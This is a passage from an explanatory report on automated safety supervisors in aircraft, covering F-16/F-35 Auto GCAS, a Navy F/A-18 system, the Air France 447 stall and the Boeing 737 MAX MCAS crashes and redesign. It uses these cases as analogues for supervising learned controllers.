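| Aircraft 5% faster than measured | 253 m | 19 m |
| Dive 3° steeper than measured | 270 m | 36 m |
| Pull reaches 4 g instead of 5 g | 278 m | 44 m |
| Delay half a second longer | 284 m | 50 m |
| All four together | 407 m | 173 m |

Each metre of error in the stored terrain heights adds a metre to these figures. A horizontal position error matters mainly in mountains. On a 30° slope, a 50 m position error makes the ground 29 m higher or lower than predicted.

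The calculation leaves out the change in the aircraft's speed during the pull-up and the time it takes to reach 5 g. Auto GCAS uses a model of the aircraft's performance instead.

### Why the system waits until the last moment

A buffer of 173 m would cover every case in the table, but it would also make the system interrupt pilots who were diving on purpose. Fighter pilots routinely dive towards targets and fly close to the ground, so the designers needed to know how late the system had to activate to avoid bothering an alert pilot.

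Hobbs and colleagues describe a 1995 study that measured how long pilots would wait before pulling up. Pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. After each run they rated the timing, their anxiety and how aggressive the manoeuvre was. The researchers expressed the results as "time available", the time left before a recovery would just scrape the ground, and chose a threshold of 1.5 seconds. If the system takes over with less time left, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the activation does not count as a nuisance.

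The system therefore doesn't need to detect whether the pilot is conscious. If the aircraft is still diving with less than 1.5 seconds available, the pilot has probably lost awareness of the danger, whatever the reason.

In the example, 1.5 seconds corresponds to 150 m of height, so the buffer cannot exceed 150 m. That is less than the 173 m needed to cover all four errors. Engineers then have to make the prediction more accurate, accept some nuisance activations, or accept that an unlucky combination of errors could cause a crash.

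The limit also explains why the recovery is so violent. In *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025), a well-timed recovery must be as hard as the aircraft's limits allow, and the lowest point of its path must just touch the buffer. A gentler 3 g pull from the same dive would need 264 m instead of 134 m. The system would have to start it 1.3 seconds earlier, which would use up most of the 1.5 seconds before allowing for any error.

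Low flying leaves even less room. In a 5° dive at 200 m/s, the aircraft descends at only 17 m/s, or 26 m in 1.5 seconds. A 50 m buffer would trigger the recovery almost 3 seconds before it was necessary. Auto GCAS therefore has two settings. "Norm" has buffers large enough for most flying, and "min" has smaller buffers for flying close to the ground, which give less protection.

### Why preventing collisions comes last

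The designers required the system to do no harm, not interfere, and prevent collisions, in that order of priority. The system therefore does nothing if it cannot establish that a recovery would help.

"Do no harm" comes first because the system has enough authority to cause a crash. If the inertial navigation system failed and reported the wrong attitude, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Monitors therefore check the hardware and software that Auto GCAS relies on, and they block automatic recoveries until any detected failure clears. The system also stays inactive during aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could cause a collision with the tanker. It is inactive too when the aircraft is too slow or its angle of attack is too high, because the wings may be unable to produce the 5 g that the prediction assumes. At a given air density, halving the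 speed cuts the available lift to a quarter.

The "do not interfere" requirement prohibits nuisance activations, including during a landing, which looks much like a slow approach to a collision. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. The FAA VAIL Project adds that repeated false recoveries could distract or disorient a pilot.

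Real emergencies are so rare that false activations would outnumber them even at a low rate. Suppose a fleet flies 150,000 hours a year and encounters three real emergencies. A system that caught all three but took over wrongly once every 1,000 hours would make 150 false recoveries, or 50 for each rescue. A system that caught only two but never activated falsely might save more lives over time, because pilots would leave it on. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with lift doors, whose designers accept many false alarms because an unnecessary reopening does little harm.

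The ranking makes sense for an aircraft that a competent pilot normally flies safely. If Auto GCAS does nothing, the pilot is no worse off than without it. A supervisor around an unproven learned controller can't rely on this in the same way, because staying inactive would leave that controller flying the aircraft.

### What the pilot sees and can do

The pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one manually, choose between the two settings, or turn the system off. Manual activation could help a pilot who recognizes that they are disoriented. The head-up display, which projects information into the pilot's view ahead, shows what the system is doing. Auto GCAS must notify the pilot when a recovery begins and ends and when the aircraft is too slow to perform one. It also records each activation for engineers to examine later.

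According to Hobbs and colleagues, the off switch increased pilots' trust in the system. The override carries a risk, because a disoriented pilot may be awake but wrong about which way is up. The designers accepted that risk under "do no harm", since the pilot may have information the computer lacks, such as knowledge of an error in the terrain data. If a learned controller replaced the pilot, the override would have to belong to a human supervisor or a separate monitor. If the learned controller could cancel a recovery, the safety guarantee would depend on software that nobody had been able to verify.

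### Service on the F-16 and F-35

Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA developed Auto GCAS over nearly three decades. Flight tests that led to the fielded version began on an F-16 in 2009. Air Combat Command reports 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures by autumn 2010. If those recoveries were a fair sample of real emergencies, the true failure rate would very likely be below 0.2%. But test pilots choose their dives in advance, so the sample may include few of the unusual faults and attitudes that occur in service.

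The US Air Force began using the system on newer F-16s in late 2014, although Air & Space Forces Magazine dates the first installations to 2013. More than 600 F-16s had it by 2016. Engineers finished testing it on the F-35 in 2018, and it entered service on that aircraft in 2019. The F-35 programme office expected it to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of the fleet.

The highest official count, in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Lockheed Martin claims 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither count is dated, so the true total may now be higher. These rescues are more convincing than they would be for a system that intervened earlier, because an aircraft within 1.5 seconds of an unavoidable crash, with a pilot who had not reacted, would probably have hit the ground.

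There is less evidence on failures. The FAA VAIL Project states that the F-16 had no controlled flight into terrain in the more than eight years since Auto GCAS was installed, but it gives no accident records. The claim also covers only one type of accident. An equipped fighter can still crash after an engine failure or during a landing, and Auto GCAS offers no protection when it is switched off or has blocked itself after a fault. The Air Force Research Laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98%, but not all, of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain. After the 2016 rescue, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the test squadron was still testing fixes for problems found in the field.

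### A version for the F/A-18

The US Navy and Marine Corps lost several F/A-18s in accidents between 2010 and 2016 and developed their own system for the older models. According to *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026), the system first gives visual and audible warnings. If the pilot doesn't respond, it levels the wings, pulls up and returns control at a safe altitude. The older F/A-18s have manual throttles, so the system can move the control surfaces but cannot add thrust.

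The Navy tested for nuisance activations separately. One squadron flew 32 flights to check how the system responded to different dives. Another flew 16 over desert and mountains to confirm that it stayed inactive when it should. The two then flew 16 more together. Briggs, a public affairs officer for the programme, reports only minor anomalies and no design changes. The Navy planned to begin installing the system in 2026.

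The newer F/A-18E/F and the related EA-18G are next in line for Auto GCAS, and their designers may be able to automate the throttle as well. The Navy said in its budget request for 2026, quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025), that Auto GCAS could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 accidents over the previous two decades. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* reports that Canada and Australia will also upgrade their aircraft.

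Airliners have not adopted automatic ground collision avoidance. They carry ground-proximity warning systems, which leave the recovery to the crew. A test pilot who had worked on the F-16 and F-35 systems told Aviation Today (2018) that he expected commercial jets to adopt the technology soon, but Boeing and Airbus said they had no near-term plans for it.

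## Jetliner warnings and control-mode changes: Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, stalled at high altitude and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. A fixed layer of the A330's flight software determines which automatic functions may run, much as a supervisor does around a learning controller, although nothing in the A330's software learns or adapts. When this layer detected unreliable airspeeds, it disconnected the autopilot and handed control to the pilots, who in effect became the backup controller. They did not understand what had happened, and within a minute the aircraft had left its flight envelope. The fullest account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation safety investigation agency.

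### Red, amber and a seven-line screen

A jetliner's warning system informs the crew but cannot fly the aircraft. Each alert is a small state machine that switches on when a measurement crosses a threshold, and off when the condition clears or, for some alerts, when the crew cancels it. On the A330, a central screen called the ECAM lists failures and, in most cases, the actions to take.

Red messages are warnings and amber ones are cautions. If the autopilot disconnects by itself, the crew get a red message, a Master Warning light and a sound like a cavalry charge. If the autothrust, which sets engine power, disconnects by itself, the message is amber. The engines then stay at their current thrust, and a chime sounds every five seconds until a pilot takes manual control of the thrust.

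The ECAM shows these messages on seven lines, highest priority first. If they don't all fit, a green arrow points down, and the crew must deal with the first messages and clear them to see the rest.

Ranking alerts by urgency doesn't help when one of them is false. The BEA recounts two Boeing 757 accidents in 1996 in which faulty pressure readings set off the overspeed and stall warnings together. Crews respond to the first by slowing down and to the second by speeding up. In the second accident, on a flight from Lima, maintenance staff had left adhesive tape over the sensors for static pressure, the pressure of the undisturbed air. The aircraft also had a ground proximity warning, which announces "sink rate" or "pull up" when an aircraft is about to hit the surface. Unlike the automatic pull-up in fighters, this warning works only if the crew believe it. It sounded correctly just before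 the aircraft struck the sea, but by then the crew had spent about half an hour with contradictory instruments.

Designers also suppress alerts when the data behind them would be meaningless. The A330's stall warning relies on sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing, and these sensors need enough airflow to work. If all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning cannot sound. An A330 moving that slowly is normally on the ground, so the rule prevents unwanted warnings.

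### One and a half degrees from a stall warning

A wing stalls when its angle of attack becomes too large. The A330's stall warning sounds when the highest valid angle-of-attack reading exceeds a threshold that depends on the Mach number, the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound. The threshold is constant up to about Mach 0.3, declines until about Mach 0.75 and then drops more steeply.

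At Mach 0.8 in cruise, the margin between the normal angle of attack and the threshold is only about 1.5°. The BEA gives the loss of speed that corresponds to each extra degree as 25 knots in cruise. The aircraft would therefore have to slow by

$$1.5 \times 25 = 37.5 \text{ knots},$$

or about 40 knots, to set off the warning in level flight. On take-off or approach, a degree corresponds to only 5 knots.

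Pulling the nose up can use up the same margin without any loss of speed. Lift is roughly proportional to $V^2(\alpha - \alpha_0)$, where $V$ is the airspeed, $\alpha$ the angle of attack and $\alpha_0$ the angle at which the wing produces no lift. If the lift stays constant, each degree costs $V / 2(\alpha - \alpha_0)$ knots. At an indicated 272 knots, a cost of 25 knots per degree means that

$$\alpha - \alpha_0 = \frac{272}{2 \times 25} \approx 5.4°.$$

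An extra 1.5° at the same speed then raises the lift by 1.5/5.4, or about 28%. By this rough estimate, which ignores the effect of Mach number on lift, a pull of 1.3 g is enough to trigger the warning. An upward gust of about 12 knots is also enough, because the aircraft's true airspeed is about 460 knots.

Turbulence can therefore briefly set off the warning when the aircraft is in no danger. The warning is designed for flight without the normal stall protection, so crews almost never hear it in service, and when they do, it may be one of these brief activations. The BEA thought such activations could damage the warning's credibility.

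### Normal, alternate and direct law

An A330 pilot moves a side-stick, and computers translate its movements into positions for the control surfaces. Airbus calls the rules the computers use "control laws".

| Law | Stick forward or back | Stick left or right | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Commands a load factor | Commands a rate of roll | Limits on attitude, load factor, high speed and angle of attack |
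| Alternate 1 | Commands a load factor | Commands a rate of roll | Reduced; a stall warning replaces the limit on angle of attack |
| Alternate 2 | Commands a load factor | Moves the ailerons and spoilers directly | Reduced, again with a stall warning |
| Direct | Moves the surfaces directly | Moves the surfaces directly | None, apart from the stall warning |

In normal law, a pilot can hold the stick fully back without stalling the aircraft. Alternate law removes that guarantee, but the aircraft's pitch response stays almost the same.

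Airspeed faults can cause the control mode to change. The A330 has three independent systems for measuring airspeed, and the flight control computers normally use the median. If the systems read 275, 274 and 90 knots, the median is 274, and the computers reject the 90 and average the other two. If the remaining two later differ by too much, the computers reject them as well and change to alternate 2 law.

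A median gives no protection if two systems fail together. For example, readings of 275, 90 and 85 knots have a median of 90. A second rule therefore switches the control law to alternate 2 whenever the median falls by more than 30 knots in one second. Slowing that quickly would require a deceleration of more than 1.5 g, which an airliner cannot achieve.

The crew see an ECAM message that the aircraft is in alternate law and has lost protections, but the message doesn't specify which ones. Flight 447 was in a variant called alternate 2B, which kept the load factor limit but not the high- and low-speed protections. The only explicit sign of this was a small red flag, "SPD LIM", beside the speed scale.

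### Four minutes and 23 seconds

An aircraft calculates its airspeed from the difference between static pressure and the pressure of the oncoming air, which it measures with forward-facing tubes called Pitot probes. The probes have heaters, but at high altitude ice crystals can enter faster than the heaters melt them. The probes then measure too little pressure until the crystals clear, usually within a minute or two. In the BEA's example, an A330 at 35,000 ft with iced probes shows 97 knots instead of 272. Because the altitude calculation includes a correction for Mach number, the altimeter also reads about 300 ft low.

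Flight 447 was at 35,000 ft, at night and in cloud, when this happened. The captain had gone to rest about ten minutes earlier. A copilot with 2,936 flying hours was at the controls in the right-hand seat, and a more experienced copilot was in the left.

At 2:10:05 UTC the autopilot disconnected and the control law changed to alternate 2B. The autothrust disconnected within seconds. A gust rolled the aircraft 8° to the right, and the copilot flying moved his stick rapidly from side to side, almost from stop to stop, and also pulled it back. In ten seconds the nose was 11° above the horizon, and the aircraft began to climb at up to 7,000 ft per minute, losing speed.

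His colleague said they had lost the speeds, read out some of the ECAM messages, then noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. At 2:10:36, after being wrong for 29 seconds, the left-hand speed display became correct again and showed 223 knots, about 50 fewer than before the climb.

The stall warning sounded continuously from 2:10:51. The copilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling back. The movable horizontal stabiliser, which the computers adjusted in response to his commands, moved from 3° to 13° nose-up in about a minute and stayed there. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 ft and then began to fall. About 15 seconds after the warning began, all three airspeeds were valid and agreed, so the fault that had caused the handover had cleared while the aircraft was stalling.

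When the captain returned at about 2:11:42, the aircraft was descending at 10,000 ft per minute with its nose still up and an angle of attack above 40°. He did not identify the stall either. The ground proximity warning sounded at 2:14:17, 11 seconds before the recording ended. At that rate of descent, the aircraft was then about 2,000 ft above the sea. The warning was to pull up, which is the opposite of what a stalled aircraft needs.

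The BEA simulated the first minute and found that if the pilot had not touched the stick, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left but hardly changed its pitch or altitude. The aircraft was therefore recoverable at the handover, provided that the pilot, as the backup controller, did very little.

### Why the stall warning stopped

The continuous stall warning lasted 54 seconds and stopped around the time the captain came into the cockpit. By then the aircraft was so deeply stalled that the air was meeting the probes from far below, and the measured speeds had dropped below 60 knots. Under the inhibition rule, this made the angle-of-attack readings invalid, which stopped the warning.

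When the copilot lowered the nose, the angle of attack decreased, the measured speeds rose and the stall warning started again. The warning stopped when he raised the nose. It came back ten times after 2:11:45, and at least twice he responded by pulling back, which stopped the warning but deepened the stall. Judged by the sound alone, pulling back appeared to solve the problem, and lowering the nose, which was the correct action, appeared to cause it.

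The inhibition rule worked as designed, but the absence of a warning could mean either that the wing was not stalled or that the computers could not determine whether it was. A separate indication for the second case would have removed the ambiguity.

The iced probes probably interfered with the warning much earlier too. The first nose-up inputs produced about 1.4 g, excluding turbulence, and set off two short bursts of the warning within nine seconds of the handover. The warning should have sounded for longer, but with all three probes iced, the computers worked from a very low Mach number, which raised the warning threshold to about 10°, well above the real angle of attack. The icing had also removed the stall protection that the warning was meant to replace.

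The BEA suggests that a stall warning that operates at all times might be beneficial. It would have to rely on the angle-of-attack sensors even when the airspeed readings are implausible, and those sensors can also fail, as they did in two later Boeing 737 MAX accidents. Such a warning might not have saved flight 447. The investigators thought it was doubtless too late to recover by the time the captain returned, and the crew had already heard the warning for almost a minute without responding.

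### What the crew had to work with

The computers had detected the pattern that blocked probes produce and changed the control law in response. The ECAM showed the crew the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, the autothrust and some protections, but displayed no message that the airspeeds were unreliable. Pilots learn to read the ECAM once the aircraft is under control, because it usually leads them to the right procedure. Here the messages changed quickly and did not lead the crew to it, and reading them drew attention away from the flight path.

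One of the messages gave a maximum speed, 330 knots or Mach 0.82, but no minimum. The BEA thinks this may have encouraged a fear of flying too fast. Pilots' training treats high-speed stalls as seriously as low-speed ones, and the upper limit on the speed scale was only about ten knots above the cruising speed. Later in the stall, the copilot flying said he had the impression they had speed, then cut the thrust and tried to extend the speedbrakes. Other actions, such as applying full thrust, suited a stall at low altitude. He may also have believed that the aircraft could not stall, which would have been true in normal law.

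The flight director, which displays a pair of crossbars on the main flight instrument to show a pilot which way to steer, added to the confusion. After an airspeed fault, the autopilot and autothrust stay off until the crew press a button, but the crossbars come back automatically about a second after two sets of data agree. On flight 447 they vanished and returned several times. When they returned, their target had changed from the cruising altitude to a rate of climb, first 6,000 and then 1,400 ft per minute, and the only sign of the change was a line of small text at the top of the display. When the continuous stall warning began, the bars indicated that the nose should go slightly up. Their reappearance also made them look trustworthy, since a pilot could reasonably assume that the computers would not display an invalid command.

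An alert chord also competed with other cockpit sounds, repeating for 34 of the 46 seconds between the handover and the continuous stall warning. The crew could have cancelled it with the Master Warning button, which was unlit, but at 2:10:47 one of them pressed the lit Master Caution button next to it, and the chord continued. Experiments cited by the BEA suggest that people under a heavy workload tend to favour what they see over what they hear, particularly when the two conflict. The stall warning had no visual symbol of its own because the usual stall marker was missing from the speed scale.

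The stick also gave the pilots little indication of falling speed. On a conventional aircraft, a pilot has to pull harder and harder to hold altitude as the speed drops. In alternate law, the A330 holds its flight path with the stick centred, so if the thrust is too low, it will slow down until it stalls, even if the pilot never pulls back. Regulators had accepted this behaviour because the protections in normal law make it harmless, but Air France 447 had lost those protections.

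### Whether another crew would have coped

The investigators studied 13 earlier flights on which A330s or related A340s lost valid airspeed readings in cruise. All 13 stayed within their flight envelopes, and most altitude changes were limited to about 1,000 ft. Several crews deliberately descended after a stall warning, once by 3,500 ft. These flights are evidence that the handover was survivable and that the long nose-up input on flight 447 was unusual.

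These 13 flights are also evidence that the official safeguard did not work. Under the Airbus and Air France procedure for unreliable airspeed, pilots were to switch off the autopilot, flight director and autothrust and set a known pitch and thrust. The BEA found no sign that any of the 13 crews had done this, and four had not recognised the problem as one of unreliable airspeed. The stall warning sounded on nine of the flights. In a wider group of 17 events, many crews who heard it thought it inconsistent with the situation. Seven of the 13 crews re-engaged an autopilot, two of them while the airspeeds agreed with each other but were wrong.

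When the autopilot disconnected on another A330 in 2003, both pilots first reacted much like the pilot on flight 447. They pulled back on their sticks, one of them all the way to the stop. The angle of attack reached 10° and the load factor swung between 1.96 g and −0.26 g before they regained control.

The airline, the manufacturer and the authorities had all known about probe icing and were working on better probes. They considered the remaining risk under control because a procedure existed and none of the known events had ended in a large deviation. The BEA observes that this belief kept them from noticing that crews repeatedly failed to apply the procedure. In run-time assurance terms, crews applying the procedure were the backup controller, which the organizations had assumed would work and never verified.

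The pilots of flight 447 had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator a few months earlier, but at low altitude, without the many ECAM messages of the accident flight, and knowing what was coming. Their stall exercises had also been at low altitude, where pilots notice the falling speed but get no sense of how small the angle-of-attack margin is in cruise.

### Findings, verdicts and changes

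The BEA's summary lists the inconsistent airspeeds first, followed by failures in the crew's response. The crew made control inputs that destabilised the flight path, did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the relevant procedure, noticed the climb late, and did not recognise the approaching stall or the stall itself. In its analysis, however, the BEA says that any crew would normally be surprised by the autopilot disconnection and that other crews would also be liable not to react to the first stall warning. It also questions whether the flight directors should return automatically and proposes adding a visual stall signal to the audible one.

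The investigators made 41 recommendations to authorities in several countries and to the International Civil Aviation Organization. Those on the aircraft and its crew cover certification, cockpit ergonomics, pilot training, flight simulators and the arrangements for relieving a captain. The others deal with flight recorders, air traffic control, search and rescue, and how airlines and regulators learn from incidents.

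In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody could prove these had caused the crash. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reversed the decision and held the two companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The presiding judge said that the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. At the first trial prosecutors had asked for the charges to be dropped, but in November 2025 they requested convictions, according to Bir's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash* (2026).

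Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000, and both said they would appeal. They have consistently blamed pilot error. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) quotes a French pilots' union that called it unacceptable to hold the pilots solely responsible without considering the systemic failures.

The verdict and the investigation conflict less than they appear to. The BEA doesn't apportion blame, and its list of events records what happened in the cockpit, while the court asked who could have prevented it. But "solely" is hard to reconcile with the fact that 13 crews kept control after similar failures. The case against the companies is stronger on what they knew beforehand. An AP investigation found that Airbus had known of problems with this type of probe since at least 2002 but did not replace the probes until after the crash.

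AP reports that the accident led to new rules on airspeed sensors and pilot training. Better probes make this handover rarer, so fewer pilots will have experienced one. Training can partly make up for that, but the BEA doubted that a simulator session could reproduce the variety of possible failures or the shock of an unexpected one.

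## The Boeing 737 MAX: automatic action on false data

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed on 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, one sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall, which caused a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to repeatedly trim the nose down. MCAS opposed the pilots' control inputs, whereas the software on Air France 447 had responded to bad data by handing control to the pilots.

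MCAS did not learn or adapt. Boeing designed it to improve handling, not to supervise another controller, but it worked much like a supervisor. It monitored a measurement and acted without the pilot's approval when the measurement crossed a limit. It is therefore a test of the idea that simplicity makes a protective layer safe.

### Why Boeing added MCAS

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and further forward. Near a stall and in tight turns, these engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow (FAA, 2020). MCAS restored the required feel by moving the horizontal stabiliser slightly nose-down, so the pilot had to pull harder.

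The stabiliser is the small wing at the tail, with the elevators hinged to its trailing edge. The control column moves the elevators, but the whole stabiliser can also pivot. Pilots trim the aircraft by pivoting the stabiliser until they no longer need to push or pull on the column. The cockpit scale shows the stabiliser's position from 0 units (fully nose-down) to about 17, and one unit is one degree.

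MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. It read the angle of attack from a single vane on the side of the nose. The aircraft had a second vane, but only one of the two flight control computers ran MCAS on any flight, and it used the vane on its own side. When the angle of attack exceeded a threshold that varied with Mach number, MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27° per second, by up to 2.5° at low speed and less at high speed. The largest movement took

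$$\frac{2.5}{0.27} \approx 9.3 \text{ s}.$$

Once the angle of attack had fallen far enough, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.

Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on flight 610, MCAS was designed on the assumption that pilots would then trim the aircraft completely. Releasing the switches therefore reset MCAS. If the measured angle of attack was still high five seconds later, MCAS issued a new command from the stabiliser's current position.

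If the vane was stuck at a high reading, MCAS would move the stabiliser nose-down only once if the pilot never touched the trim switches, but would do so again after each small correction. If MCAS moved the stabiliser 2.5° each time and the pilot reversed only 0.5°, trim that started at 5.4 units would reach the nose-down stop during the third command.

Earlier 737s had a safeguard, a cutout that stopped the stabiliser from trimming nose-down when the pilot pulled the column back. MCAS had to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled the cutout whenever MCAS was active.

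### Lion Air 610

The day before the accident, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the aircraft's left vane. The replacement had a calibration error from an earlier repair and read about 21° too high. KNKT found that a correctly performed installation test would have revealed the error. The engineer did not record the test readings, and the photographs offered as evidence did not show this aircraft's test.

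MCAS activated repeatedly on the next flight. The crew switched off the trim motor and continued to Jakarta. They had discussed the repair with the engineer before departure, and KNKT thinks this may have helped them identify the problem. In the log, they reported airspeed and altitude disagreements and a warning light for the system that simulates control forces. Engineers in Jakarta flushed the air-pressure modules, cleaned an electrical connector and released the aircraft for flight 610.

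The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started as the nose lifted on take-off and continued for most of the flight. The false angle of attack also affected the captain's airspeed and altitude readings, so the displays showed that these readings disagreed with the first officer's. A voice warning announced low airspeed when the captain's display showed 306 knots.

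When the flaps finished retracting, the trim ran nose-down for about ten seconds. The captain called for the flaps to be extended again, which disabled MCAS, though the crew could not have known this from their training. They retracted the flaps again less than three minutes later. Over about the next five minutes, MCAS issued 21 nose-down commands. The captain countered them, usually trimming for at least as long as MCAS had, and held the aircraft near 5,000 ft.

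Meanwhile, the first officer looked for the unreliable airspeed checklist and then read it aloud. It was little help because the two airspeeds differed by only about 15 knots, below the checklist's threshold of 20. Air traffic control also gave the crew eight heading instructions after they reported a flight control problem.

At 23:30:48 UTC, the captain asked the first officer to take over but did not mention that he had been trimming constantly. The table shows the last minute of the flight, using KNKT's figures.

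| Time (UTC) | Trim command | Trim afterwards, units | First officer's pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | MCAS, nose-down for 8 s | 3.4 | – |
| 23:31:08 | First officer, nose-up for 1 s | 3.5 | – |
| 23:31:15 | MCAS, nose-down for 3 s | 2.9 | 65 lb |
| 23:31:17 | First officer, nose-up for 1 s, then 4 s | 3.4 | – |
| 23:31:27 | MCAS, nose-down for 8 s | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 23:31:36 | First officer, nose-up for 2 s | 1.3 | – |
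| 23:31:43 | MCAS, nose-down for 4 s | 0.3 | 93 lb |
| 23:31:46 | First officer, nose-up for 2 s | – | – |
| 23:31:53 | MCAS, until the recording ends | – | – |

The pull peaked at 103 lb. Certification tests allow at most 75 lb, applied briefly with both hands. KNKT notes that the first officer's training records mentioned difficulty handling the aircraft. But even the captain succeeded only as long as he kept countering a function he had never heard of.

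### What the crews had to work with

No pilot manual or training course for the MAX mentioned MCAS. The aircraft should also have displayed an "AOA DISAGREE" message when the two vanes differed by at least 10° for 10 seconds. Boeing had included this message on new 737s as standard since 2006, but the MAX's display software activated it only for airlines that had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge. About 20% had, but Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided it did not affect safety, and scheduled a correction for 2020. Neither crashed aircraft had a cockpit indication of a possible sensor failure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns*.

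The message might not have saved flight 610 once it was airborne, because the checklist for the message contained no action and did not mention trim. It would probably have been more useful the night before, when it could have led the engineers on the ground to the vane.

Boeing had considered unwanted MCAS activation during certification and rated it "major", two levels below the most serious category. In simulator tests, pilots could counter it with the elevators alone. Boeing also expected crews to notice the moving trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier control column, and to treat continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabiliser, for which they had a procedure. But on flight 610 the nose-down trim stopped whenever the captain used his trim switches and resumed several seconds later, while the stick shaker and the airspeed disagreement suggested other problems.

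### Ethiopian 302

On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to give crews a revised runaway stabiliser procedure. The agency had concluded from the flight before the accident that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the problem could handle it using existing procedures. One crew's success was weak evidence for this, especially since that crew had just discussed the faulty equipment with an engineer.

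Four months later, flight 302 crashed after taking off from Addis Ababa. Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau found in its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) that a broken angle-of-attack sensor set off a series of warnings and then repeated MCAS commands, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reports that the bureau named the repeated commands as the probable cause.

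This crew did use the cutout switches, which remove power from the trim motor. That stops MCAS but also disables the pilots' electric trim, leaving them only a hand-turned wheel. The crew could not trim the aircraft with the wheel because the stabiliser was already too far nose-down and the aircraft was flying very fast. Air loads rise with the square of speed, so accelerating from 250 to 350 knots nearly doubles them. Pulling back on the column to hold the nose up adds to the load on the stabiliser mechanism. The crew appear to have restored power to the trim motor, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

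US and Ethiopian investigators disagree about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopian report, as quoted by AirInsight, describes unexplained electrical faults in the weeks before the crash. The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, found that the sensor's vane had broken off after hitting an object, most likely a bird. It also called the Ethiopian finding on missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent operators the information four months before the crash. The NTSB (2022) published its comments separately after the Ethiopian report omitted them. The dispute over the sensor matters little for MCAS's design, because bird strikes and wiring faults are both foreseeable and either could produce a false reading from one sensor.

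### The redesign

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to return to service in November 2020. The agency required that safe flight no longer depend on how quickly a crew carried out a procedure after a stabiliser failure. The table lists the main changes and the failures they address.

| Failure | Change |
|---|---|
| One false sensor reading triggered MCAS | The computers compare both vanes. If they differ by more than 5.5° for a set time, MCAS and the related speed trim function switch off for the rest of the flight |
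| The pilots' trim switches reset MCAS | MCAS can activate only once each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold. It must fall well below the threshold before MCAS can act again |
| Repeated commands overpowered the elevators | MCAS switches off if the stabiliser moves too far from its position at the first activation. The remaining elevator movement is enough to hold level flight |
| The disagreement message was missing | The message works on every aircraft |
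| Crews faced many alerts and no suitable checklist | Boeing revised or added eight procedures, and pilots must complete new training |
| A fault inside a flight control computer could also move the stabiliser | Each computer checks the other's trim commands and can block them |

The 5.5° threshold allows for manufacturing tolerances and brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the aircraft. When the vanes agree within this threshold, the software takes the median of the two current readings and its previous output. If one vane steadily reads 4° and the other swings between 1° and 7°, the output stays at 4°.

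These changes would have blocked MCAS on flight 610 in two ways. The vanes differed by 21°, far more than the comparison permits. The new software also requires the angle of attack to rise past the threshold after the flaps have retracted, and the faulty vane read high throughout.

If the electronics detect a failed vane circuit, MCAS continues using the other vane alone. The FAA accepted this because a second failure on the same flight is very unlikely and could cause only one command of at most 2.5°.

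The revised runaway stabiliser checklist covers trim movement that is inappropriate for the flight conditions, even if it is not continuous, and includes a note that slowing down makes the hand wheel easier to turn. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) replaced the emergency order of 2018. European regulators reviewed the design themselves and set their own conditions for the aircraft's return, which they published in EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021).

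Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* argues that MCAS needed only small changes to make a false activation harmless. The added logic is short, but to choose it, engineers had to consider how MCAS would respond to a reading that stayed wrong for a whole flight.

### A third source of angle of attack

Comparing two vanes can show that they disagree but not which one is wrong. In December 2022 the US Congress required an additional, calculated source of angle of attack on the MAX, and a way for crews to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. New aircraft of every MAX version must comply from one year after the MAX 10, the longest version, is certified, and airlines must modify existing aircraft within three years of that certification.

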